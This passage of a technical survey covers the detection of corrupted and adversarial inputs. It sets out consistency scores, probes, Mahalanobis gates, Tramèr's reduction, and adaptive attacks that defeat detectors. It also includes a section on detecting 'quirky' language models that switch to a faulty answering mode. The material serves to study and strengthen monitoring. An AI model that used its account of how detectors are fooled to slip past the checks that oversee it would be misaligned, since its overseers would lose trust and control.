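| Consistency under perturbation | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Movement of the network's features under perturbation | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Softmax confidence is worse than chance because the attacks make the network assign very high confidence to the wrong class. Kalita and Singh wrote down in advance that consistency would beat softmax confidence, and it did in all 42 runs at every strength. Measuring how far the network's features moved under the same six perturbations worked better than consistency at all three strengths.

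Attacks of this kind usually push images off the manifold, so the result is weak evidence about corruptions that stay on it. The score probably succeeds because the attack moves the image into a small region where the network is wrong, and a blur or rotation moves it out again. The altered Kerikeri sign is different because it still shows 80 after a two-degree rotation.

On natural errors, consistency was worse than the confidence it was meant to improve on. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence. Kalita and Singh explain this with the logit margin γ, the gap between the two largest logits. If a perturbation changes the logits by a vector Δ, it can change the label only if

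$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

To change the label, a perturbation must move the winning logit and a rival by a combined total of at least the margin γ. Two coordinates of a vector can't add up to more than √2 times its length, so ‖Δ‖ must be at least γ/√2. We already know γ from the unperturbed output, so the perturbations add information only if ‖Δ‖ tends to differ between right and wrong predictions with the same margin. Among images with similar margins, ‖Δ‖ predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

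One network classified 63% of the retinal scans correctly, but it gave 91% of the perturbed versions the same label it had given the original. It recognized only 12% of the scans that showed drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers. Only 8% of the training scans showed drusen, compared with a quarter of the test scans. On average over all the networks the researchers trained on these scans, adjusting the outputs for this difference raised the share of drusen scans recognized from 14% to 53%. The members of an ensemble trained on the same scans would probably share much of this bias, so they could agree on wrong answers.

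Averaging a network's confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image detected natural errors better than measuring how consistent its answers were across the copies. On the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, average confidence had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.904 for consistency and 0.920 for ordinary confidence.

The consistency score also fails against attacks designed to evade it. On four of the networks, an attack that put heavy weight on stable predictions cut the detection AUROC to 0.09 at 4 levels and 0.05 at 8, so the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones. But only 6% and 9% of these attacks changed the network's prediction. An attack that put less weight on stability is more worrying, because it changed the prediction 70% and 86% of the time, with a detection AUROC of 0.67 in both cases. Kalita and Singh tried only this one form of adaptive attack and don't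 claim that the score makes a network robust.

### What a probe learns from examples

To train a probe, engineers run clean and corrupted inputs through a network, record the activations h from some layer and label each record. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability of corruption:

$$\Pr(\text{corrupted}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

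Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make this probability high for corrupted examples and low for clean ones. If the two groups are equally common and the probe's probabilities are exactly right, the weighted sum equals the log-likelihood ratio between corrupted and clean activations. The probe then matches the best possible gate on those activations, which an out-of-distribution score generally can't do without examples of corruption.

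In the two-direction example, suppose the probe reads u and v directly and learns from points shifted by +0.5 along u. With enough examples, it learns the score 0.5u − 0.125, which is the log-likelihood ratio. The table compares the probe with a gate that rejects low-density points, when both have a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Corruption at test time | Catch rate of the probe | Catch rate of the density score |
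|---|---|---|
| +0.5 along u, as in training | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| −0.5 along u | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| +0.5 along v | 5% | more than 99% |
| Reversed sign of u | 5% | 5% |

Training the probe on examples of one corruption nearly doubles the catch rate for that corruption. It also makes the probe worse than random rejection for a shift in the opposite direction, and useless for a shift across the manifold that the density score would almost always catch. A designer could add all of these shifts to the training set, but the probe would still have no examples of corruptions nobody anticipated.

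Kalita and Singh observed this dependence on corrupted photographs. They trained a simple classifier to predict errors from softmax confidence, then added the consistency measurements as extra inputs. On noisy images, the extra inputs raised the AUROC by 0.13 when the classifier had trained on labelled examples of the same type of noise, by 0.067 when it had trained on other types of noise, and by 0.002 when it had trained on every other family of corruption but no noise. On blurred images, they lowered the AUROC by 0.046 when the classifier had trained only on the other families. The classifier predicted errors rather than corruptions, but these results show how much a learned detector can depend on training on the right kind of example.

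### Processing cannot add information

The total variation bound covers probes too, however much the network has learned about images. The activations of a fixed network are a function g of the input x, so any set A of activations that a probe rejects corresponds to a set of inputs, namely those for which g(x) falls in A. The total variation distance between clean and corrupted activations is the largest difference in probability over sets of this type, while the distance between the inputs is the largest difference over all sets:

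$$\mathrm{TV}(g(P), g(Q)) = \max_A \left| Q(g(x)\in A) - P(g(x)\in A) \right| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The activations are computed from the raw input x, so a gate on them is also a gate on x, and no probe can beat the likelihood-ratio gate on x at any false alarm rate. The same limit applies to a score that uses the six altered copies of an image, since they are also computed from x.

However, processing can lose information. If a network's features discard v, the total variation distance for a shift of 0.5 along v falls from 0.988 to zero, and a probe on those features can't detect the shift even with unlimited labelled examples. Trying probes on several layers can help, since a late layer may have discarded information that an earlier one kept.

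Learned features can still be useful despite this result, because they can put information from the raw input into a form that a simple probe can use. For example, when a corruption halves u, the best gate catches 10% of corrupted points at a 5% false-alarm rate, while a linear probe on u that rejects large values catches only 0.05%. If one of the network's activations is |u|, a linear probe can match the best gate by rejecting small values of |u|, even though |u| contains no more information about the corruption than u does.

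This also explains how the perturbed copies could help against attacks. They beat softmax confidence because the network's output omitted useful information about the image. Kalita and Singh prove a related result for errors. If the movements of the logits give no information about whether a prediction is correct beyond what the original logits give, no score that combines consistency with those logits can have a higher AUROC than the best score based on the logits alone.

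### Signals that only a labelled example reveals

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) measures how much labels help detection. The study switches off random sets of attention heads, which are components of a transformer network, and records how the network's internal representation of an input changes. Each input's signature consists of 77 numbers derived from 25 such changes. An unsupervised detector computes the Mahalanobis distance between this signature and the signatures of clean training data. A supervised linear reader is trained on the same signatures, labeled as clean or foreign.

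The comparison covers 19 settings across three network designs and seven datasets of images, text and scanned documents. The table shows six of these settings. "Best unsupervised" is the highest AUROC achieved by the signature detector, Mahalanobis distance or nearest-neighbour distance. The two distances are standard scores computed on the network's ordinary features.

| Clean data and foreign data | Supervised reader | Best unsupervised | Gap |
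|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures and house numbers | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.00 |
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 0.994 | 0.927 | 0.07 |
| Film reviews and news articles | 0.972 | 0.940 | 0.03 |
| Office documents and memos | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.05 |
| Office documents and résumés | 0.992 | 0.888 | 0.10 |
| Newsgroup posts and posts about Mac hardware | 0.882 | 0.595 | 0.29 |

The gap between the best unsupervised score and a probe trained with labels is practically zero for house numbers, but the newsgroup posts show that this is not true of every pair of very different sources. The gap is largest for posts about Mac hardware, which closely resemble the other newsgroup posts. For those posts, the best unsupervised score is not much better than chance, but the probe does fairly well.

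These gaps reflect both the value of labels and a difference in features, because the supervised reader uses the signature while two of the unsupervised scores don't. For Mac hardware, the best unsupervised score also used the signature, so that comparison is fair. In another setting, which disturbed the network with random noise instead of switching off heads, the supervised reader did slightly worse than the best unsupervised score. The reader also trained on the same kind of foreign data it had to recognize, so its results don't show how a probe would handle an unfamiliar kind.

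Balachandran's explanation fits the two-direction example. Suppose clean and foreign inputs are normally distributed with the same covariance, and the foreign mean is shifted by some vector. A Mahalanobis detector's AUROC then depends only on the shift's Mahalanobis length, not its direction. The AUROC is therefore the same for shifts of +0.5 and −0.5 along u, while a supervised reader can learn the direction of the shift. In four settings that Balachandran examined, the widest tenth of the directions in the clean signatures contained 86% to 94% of the shift. The narrowest tenth contained at most 0.5%, yet received 9% to 27% of the Mahalanobis detector's weight. The useful signal was mostly in directions where clean data vary a lot, and Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those directions.

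The study's first benchmark was faulty, but it illustrates on-manifold failure. It counted memos as foreign documents, even though the network had trained on memos and the detector's clean reference data included them. The signature detector's AUROC was 0.326, because the memos looked more familiar than the other documents. The supervised reader scored 1.000. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911. A faulty scanner that sent memos to a system expecting invoices would pose the same problem if the system's network had trained on both. Memos and invoices hardly overlap, so a good gate exists, but it would have to measure something other than familiarity.

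An earlier version of the study claimed that the gap grows as foreign data become more similar to clean data, citing a correlation of −0.79 between the gap and distance from the clean data. Balachandran retracted this claim because the distance measure was a detector's AUROC, so a poor unsupervised result affected both variables. A distance measure based on a separate network gave a correlation of −0.035. This calculation uses nine pairs and leaves out the Mac hardware posts, which had the largest gap. The original claim is therefore unsupported, but the new result does not show that similarity has no effect.

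### Anomalies in a language model's activations

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests whether activations reveal that a language model has switched to a different way of answering. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a question mentions one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule, which is sometimes right, when it mentions one of 16 others, such as Bob. Both kinds of prompt are ordinary text of a kind the model has trained on.

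The detectors learned normal activations from easy questions with the first group of names, then had to separate the two groups on harder questions with new names. These are the AUROCs, averaged over tasks in which the model had learned the faulty behaviour.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor, which compares local densities | 0.846 | 0.762 |
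| Quantum entropy, which also uses unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Probe trained to recognize common misconceptions | 0.642 | Not reported |

EleutherAI's earlier research update reported a higher figure, 0.871, for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral. The quantum entropy score does best because it can search for a direction in which the test data vary more than the clean data do. It needs a set of test examples, so it doesn't suit a gate that must classify each input as it arrives. The misconception probe had labelled examples, but they were common false beliefs rather than answers from the faulty rule, and the probe transferred poorly.

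Detector performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Detectors were often nearly perfect on arithmetic. On Llama, they were close to chance for questions about city populations and the sentiment of texts, with average AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.528, although the model had learned the faulty behaviour on both. Detectors also did poorly on three other tasks with Llama, but the model hadn't learned to behave differently on those, so there was no anomalous behaviour to detect. In a second update, EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and said it was giving the work lower priority.

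The distance between the two groups in activation space predicted much of the variation in performance. For average activations μ_A and μ_B and a combined covariance Σ, the researchers measured the separation as

$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where Tr(Σ) is the total variance over all directions. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An operator can't calculate S in advance without labelled examples of the anomaly.

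Different detectors also tended to fail in the same cases. Across tasks and layers, results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for a score based on a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a larger set of features. Scores based on how much each part of the network affected the output were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activations didn't improve detection. Running several detectors on the same activations should therefore give much the same result as running one.

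These scores also don't single out wrong answers. On questions where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer, the Mahalanobis AUROC on Mistral was 0.828, slightly higher than the 0.790 on questions where it gives a wrong one. A gate based on this score would reject many correct answers because the model reached them in an unusual way. That might suit an investigator who wants to know when a model changes its behaviour, but it is a drawback for an operator who wants to stop errors.

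EleutherAI also tried Mahalanobis distance on the activations of image classifiers under adversarial attack. It detected the attacked images with an AUROC of about 0.8 for an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance for one designed to resist attacks. This may be because a robust classifier is insensitive to many small off-manifold changes, so the attacks that still affect it have to look more like natural variation, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

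## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the corruptions in the last two sections came from weather, cameras, other datasets or attacks aimed only at the classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the gate and looks for an input that the model gets wrong and the gate gives a low score. This tests a gate much more severely than ordinary corruptions do, because the attacker searches for the harmful inputs that the gate accepts, however rare they are.

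### Ten detectors from 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors that seven recent papers had proposed. They used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images, and considered three attackers. One doesn't know the detector exists, one knows everything about it, and one knows its design but not its parameters.

They measured the change needed for evasion as the Euclidean distance between the original image and the altered one. Against an undefended digit classifier, the average distance was 2.05. The percentages in the last column compare each distance with the distance for an attack on an undefended classifier.

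| What the detector does | Attack that ignores the detector | Attack that targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds, with 10% more distance |
| Trains a second network to recognize attacked images | Catches 98% on MNIST | Always succeeds, with 13% more distance |
| Trains a probe on the classifier's inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds, with 34% more distance |
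| Checks the directions in which clean images vary least | Works on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds without using those directions |
| Gives the classifier only the directions in which images vary most | Not tested separately | Succeeds more easily than against an ordinary convolutional network |
| Checks the directions of variation in inner layers | First stage catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
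| Compares a whole set of images with clean ones | Misses sets of 100 digits and of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | Not needed |
| Estimates the density of last-layer features | Works on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST, with 86% more distance |
| Measures disagreement under dropout | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time, with 80% more distance on MNIST and about five times the distance on CIFAR-10 |
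| Blurs the image before classifying it | Removes 80% of the errors | Succeeds with no extra distance |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not try to evade them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. The probe on inner layers, for example, had caught 99% of simpler attacks.

The detector that checks low-variance directions is like a gate that checks only v in the two-direction example. The border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black, so the 74 lowest-variance directions out of 784 contain less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Ordinary attacks leave faint grey marks in the border, which makes them easy to detect. But this is specific to MNIST, and an attacker can leave the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner restricted their attacks to the highest-variance directions and still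 fooled the classifier.

The density score failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the attacked pictures had a higher estimated density than the originals, even though the attacker had not tried to raise it.

Dropout was the hardest detector to evade, and the only one Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. Their first targeted attack on it failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images, but a second succeeded 98% of the time, and the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked the same as the originals. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a better one will also fail.

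Keeping the detector's parameters secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained one model on each half of the training data, attacked the first, and tried the resulting images on the second. These attacks succeeded 98% of the time against the detector with the extra class, at an average distance of 5.3. In the same experiment on undefended classifiers, the attacks also succeeded 98% of the time, at a distance of 5.1.

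Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial images from natural ones. The failure of ten detectors on two sets of small images doesn't prove that no such property exists, but a later theorem gives a more general reason to doubt strong claims about detection.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) considers a system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean input x at distance ε if it gives x the correct label y and gives every input within ε of x either the label y or a rejection. Rejecting x itself counts as a failure, so a system can't qualify by rejecting everything.

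Tramèr proves that anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2 on the same clean inputs. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and uses the label of x′. If there is no such input, it guesses.

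Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label of x̂ must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x.

If the detector rejects x̂, the search can't come up empty, because the detector accepts x and x is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find some other input x′ instead of x. By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

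$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

So x′ is also within ε of x, and the detector must either reject it or label it y. Since the detector accepts x′, the label is y, and the classifier is right. This holds for every clean input on which the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy (the share of clean inputs on which a system is robust) at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε.

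Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. If at most one bit has flipped, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearest valid message, so 010 becomes 000. This is called minimum-distance decoding. The code detects two errors and corrects one, the same factor of two as in the theorem.

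Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects x̂ whenever some input within ε/2 of x̂ gets a different label. This detector accepts every clean input x on which the classifier is robust, because all inputs within ε/2 of x get its correct label, y. If an attacker moves such an x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result x̂, the midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The midpoint gets the label y because the classifier is robust at x, and it gets the same label as x̂ because the detector accepted x̂. Therefore x̂ also gets the label y.

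The classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on clean inputs as the detector was. But the detector built from a classifier correctly labels only the clean inputs on which the classifier was robust, so it may raise many false alarms.

Both constructions change only how a trained model handles an input, so they need no new training data. The reduction therefore preserves sample complexity, but it doesn't preserve running time, because searching all the inputs near x̂ is intractable for a typical neural network. As a result, the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier, and it doesn't rule out a fast detector for a problem on which every robust classifier is slow.

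Limits on robust classifiers that hold however long the classifier runs also apply to detectors. For some tasks, earlier work proved that any classifier with high accuracy on clean inputs must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. By Tramèr's theorem, any detector with high clean accuracy on those tasks must have low robust accuracy at 2ε. The paper gives this distance as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.

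### What published detectors had implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Few of the papers reported robust accuracy directly, so where necessary he estimated it from their error rates:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{classifier's error rate})$$

The miss rate is the share of attacked images that the detector accepts. One CIFAR-10 detector had a 20% false alarm rate and a 19% miss rate, and its classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images. These rates add up to 44%, so robust accuracy was at least 56%. It may be higher, because the sum can count the same image twice.

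He then compared each claim with the best robust classifier he knew of at half the distance. These are eight of the results. "Per pixel" means the attacker may change every pixel by up to the stated fraction of the brightness range. The other distances are Euclidean.

| Dataset and distance ε | Detector's implied robust accuracy at ε | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
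| CIFAR-10, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 26/255 per pixel | 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| ImageNet, 26/255 per pixel | 7% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 per pixel | 30% | 55% |

In the second row, the detector's results imply that on at least 75 of every 100 clean images, no change up to a distance of 2.9 would get a wrong label past the gate. By the theorem, a slow classifier could then label those 75 images correctly after any change up to 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of did this for only 30. Either the detector's designers had made a large, unreported breakthrough in robust classification, or a better attack would break their detector.

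Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known one. Tramèr describes these classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That is fair for most of them, but not for the one that implied 7% where the best known result was 5%.

The check also depends on reading each paper's results as a claim about every attack. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Their measurements may be correct for those attacks, so the survey mainly shows that the results are unlikely to extend to adaptive ones. Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors.

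The implied breakthroughs would be less surprising if a slow robust classifier were much easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether it is, but thinks the evidence suggests that it isn't, since the main obstacle to robust classification seems to be a lack of data, not of computing power.

Detectors with mathematical guarantees agree closely with the theorem. One classifier had a provable robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 per pixel, and an independently designed detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. In these cases, adding the option to reject roughly doubled the distance that the system could withstand.

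### Where the theorem applies, and the record in 2026

The proof covers changes up to a given distance, for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that this excludes attacks that paste a patch onto part of an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't obey the inequality. The converse also requires a midpoint between any two inputs, which exists when distance is measured in pixel values.

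The theorem also doesn't cover arbitrary changes along the data manifold. For instance, it doesn't apply to a gate that has to catch only swapped road signs, because swapping one sign for another can change an image by a large distance. The proof that a detector yields a classifier would still work if a researcher measured distance along the manifold instead, but there are no established records of robust classification in that measure to compare with.

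When an attacker can move an image far enough to turn it into a genuine image of another class, no detector can be robust on both images. In the first row of the table, the limit of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of a different class, so an attacker can replace a genuine 5 with a genuine 6. If the gate accepts the 6 as a 6, it fails on the altered 5, and if it doesn't, it fails on the clean 6. The detector's designers had used an adaptive attack, but it evidently didn't produce this kind of replacement.

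Robust classification has improved since Tramèr's survey. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) audited RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers tested with a standard set of attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 per pixel and labels 93.6% of clean images correctly. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. The ranking's only Euclidean limit is 0.5, so it has no newer figure to replace the 30% at 1.45.

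The boldest per-pixel claims remain doubtful even against the newer record. The detector that uses the Mahalanobis score, with 81% at 20/255, implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255, and the one with 80% at 26/255 implies a classifier with 80% at 13/255. Both classifiers would beat the current record of 75.28%, which is for the easier limit of 8/255.

By the converse, the record-holding classifier would yield a detector with a robust accuracy of at most 75.28% at 16/255, given unlimited time to search. This detector would also reject at least 18% of clean images, namely those that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly, which is more false alarms than most operators could accept.

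### What evasion costs the attacker

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) point out in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that an attacker can easily cause errors or avoid suspicion, but that it is hard to do both with the same input. An attacker can usually cause errors by sending inputs that never occur in clean data, and can always avoid suspicion by sending clean inputs.

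The two-direction example shows how much the gate can hinder an attacker. Suppose the attacker starts with a point at the centre of the clean cloud, can move it by at most 0.5, and wants to change a model's numerical output as much as possible. The gate rejects points whose squared Mahalanobis distance is above 6, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%. The last column gives the distance the attacker would have to move the point to get past the gate and still change the output as much as they could without it.

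| Model's output | Largest change without a gate | Largest change that the gate accepts | Distance needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| u + 3v | 1.58 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| v | 0.50 | 0.24 | No distance is enough |

If the output depends only on u, the attacker can evade the gate without changing the attack, because the most harmful move already stays on the manifold. If it depends only on v, the gate limits the damage to about half, however far the attacker can move. In the mixed case, the attacker either does about a quarter less damage or moves almost twice as far to do the same damage.

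Most of the attacks in the 2017 tests resemble the mixed case, because the attacker could still cause errors but sometimes had to change the image more. The attacks on Kalita and Singh's consistency score involved a similar trade-off between looking stable and changing the prediction.

Two studies from the summer of 2026 reach opposite conclusions about this. In the first, *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) attacked robots that predict a short video of the future, in compressed form, before they act. A planner or safety check may rely on this prediction, and small changes to the camera image can distort it. The paper defines damage as one minus the cosine similarity between the predictions with and without the attack, so zero means no damage.

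Their detector measures how much the model's own denoiser, the component that turns noise into video, corrects the predicted future. Like a reconstruction score, this correction should be large when the prediction has left the learned manifold. Against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, the detector had an AUROC of 0.89 for the weakest attacks and 1.00 for stronger ones. The researchers then added a low detector score as a second goal of the attack and increased the weight on that goal in steps.

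| Weight on evasion | Detector's AUROC | Average detector score | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.562 | 0.279 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.407 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.345 | 0.156 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.337 | 0.064 |

They conclude that an attacker can evade the detector only by giving up the damage, which fell from 0.279 to 0.064. But in the third row, the detector already does worse than chance while 56% of the damage remains.

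The attack in the last two rows also pushes scores below the clean average of 0.369. The attacked predictions therefore look more normal than the clean ones, and a gate that also rejected unusually low scores might catch them. An attacker who aimed for the clean average would get a result between the second and third rows, where the damage is probably between 0.156 and 0.241. Whether those predictions would pass the gate depends on how widely the clean scores vary. The experiment covers only four robot tasks, so none of these figures is precise.

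### Free evasion on CIFAR-10

The second study, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), found no drawback to evading the detector, but its images were unusual. The attack makes large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 pictures so that people can no longer recognize them, while ensuring that the classifier keeps its original, correct label. In a pilot study, five participants identified only 9% of the pictures with changes about as large as those in the evasion test.

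The classifier is almost 100% confident about these inputs, even though they look like coloured noise to people. That is a problem, but they are not harmful corruptions in the sense used here, because the output still matches the true signal.

The softmax and energy scores caught none of these pictures at a 5% false alarm rate, while the Mahalanobis score caught all of them. When Borji designed the attack to account for the Mahalanobis score, that score's catch rate fell from 100% to 0%. The attack still succeeded every time, and the size of the change stayed at about 12. Borji also fitted a second Mahalanobis detector to different data. The attack had not targeted this detector, but it caught nothing either.

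The attack's success rate fell only when Borji put much more weight on evasion, to 77% at 50 times the smallest weight he tried and to 11% at 1,000 times. An attacker has no reason to use weights that large, because the smallest weight already removed every alarm.

Borji concludes that no feature-distance detector in the study resists an adaptive attacker. The evidence comes from parametric detectors, which summarize the clean features by means and covariances. Attacking the detector on the last layer also defeated a version with a separate covariance for each class, but a detector on an earlier layer still caught 22% of the pictures until the attack targeted both layers. The one non-parametric detector, which measures the angle between an input's features and those of its nearest neighbours in the training data, had caught none of the pictures even before the attack adapted, so it provides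 no evidence about how hard such a detector is to evade.

The version with a separate covariance for each class appeared to withstand the adaptive attack only because Borji had set its threshold using the same images he had fitted it to. With that threshold, it caught 100% of the attack pictures at every weight, but it also flagged 77% of new clean images rather than 5%. With a threshold based on separate images, it no longer withstood the attack.

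The studies differ mainly in the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues measure an attack's success by how far it moves the predicted future from its original position, and their detector scores that same prediction. Making the prediction look ordinary enough to evade the detector tends to pull it back towards its original position, so the attacker's two goals conflict.

In Borji's study, a correct label and a low Mahalanobis score hardly conflict, because a picture whose features lie close to the centre of its own class gets both. Borji set a minimum size for the change, whereas Chen and colleagues set a maximum. The minimum applies to the pixels, and very different pictures can have almost the same features.

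Borji's result therefore shows that the features miss some departures from the manifold of natural images. The altered pictures are far from the manifold in pixel space but look ordinary in feature space. A step along v would look ordinary in the same way to a network that discards v. None of the detectors in the study works on raw pixels, so a reconstruction score might still catch these pictures. The result doesn't establish that an attacker could also make the classifier wrong without extra difficulty.

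### Whether damage requires leaving the manifold

Chen and colleagues explain their result by arguing that being off the manifold is part of what it means to corrupt a prediction, and that an attacker who stays on it therefore can't do damage.

Their own definition of damage doesn't support this, because it measures distance from the original prediction and doesn't involve the manifold. A realistic prediction of a different future would be on the manifold but could still be far from the original. Reversing the sign of u and the attacks on letters and spheres also did harm without leaving the manifold.

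Another of their experiments comes close to a counterexample. They tried to steer the robot's prediction towards the one it would have made for the same scene under a different instruction. This closed about half the gap between the two predictions and fooled a checking program in all five trials, compared with one in five for random noise. The target was a natural prediction, so the attacker did harm by moving towards another point on the manifold. But the two predictions were already very similar, and the researchers don't report whether their detector caught the steered ones.

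Steering towards a different scene was much less successful. It closed only 21% of the gap and never fooled the checking program in eight trials, and the decoded video still showed the original scene. This supports the narrower claim that small changes to the camera image can push a prediction off the manifold more easily than they can move it to a distant point on it. The dimpled-manifold experiments gave similar results for image classifiers.

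Damaging the predictions in this study also didn't necessarily cause wrong decisions. A separate program that had to identify the robot's task from the attacked predictions was wrong only 12% of the time. On the model that Chen and colleagues used to test the detector, even a strong attack on the predictions lowered the robot's success rate only from 97.8% to 96.6%, because the robot kept correcting itself with new camera images.

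The attacks did cause real failures on another model, which uses its predictions to choose between possible actions. One attack cut the success rate from 55% to 5%, while random noise of the same size did no harm. The experiment covered a single task with 20 trials per condition and didn't include a detector. Nobody has yet measured what an attacker would have to give up to evade a detector in the case where the attack made the robot fail.

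An attacker who wants to stop the robot from working can do so by setting off the safety gate rather than evading it. In a larger test, a gate based on the denoiser had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 1.00 in an early pilot. Attacks on the gate lowered the robot's effective success rate by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on the false alarm rate.

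## When a computing budget sets the limit

The total variation bound allows a gate unlimited time. If clean and corrupted inputs differ, some gate can use the whole difference, but it might take longer than the age of the universe to decide on a single input.

### Strings that only look random

Suppose a device sends strings of 256 random bits from a physical noise source. A fault then switches it to a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer one that looks random. This generator turns 128-bit seeds into 256-bit strings. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses an example of this form, with a seed half as long as the string.

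The noise source can produce any of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings with equal probability. The generator has only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ strings. A gate that rejected exactly those strings would catch every faulty one, and its false alarm rate would be at most 2¹²⁸/2²⁵⁶. The total variation distance is therefore almost 1:

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1 - \frac{2^{128}}{2^{256}} = 1 - 2^{-128}$$

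The gate could apply this rule by trying every seed, but at a billion billion seeds a second, it would need about 11 trillion years to clear one clean string. A faster gate would have to find a pattern in the generator's output, and cryptographers design generators so that no efficient algorithm can find one.

Two distributions that differ in this way are computationally indistinguishable. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, give the standard definition, which covers families of distributions P_n and Q_n that grow with a length n. For every algorithm A whose running time grows no faster than some power of n,

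$$\left| \Pr_{x\sim Q_n}[A(x)=1] - \Pr_{x\sim P_n}[A(x)=1] \right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where negl(n) eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c. If A outputs 1 to reject an input, the left side is the gap between the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The total variation distance is the largest such gap over all gates, whereas this definition considers only efficient ones. An efficient gate that rejects 5% of clean strings therefore catches about 5% of faulty ones.

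Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if one-way functions do, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

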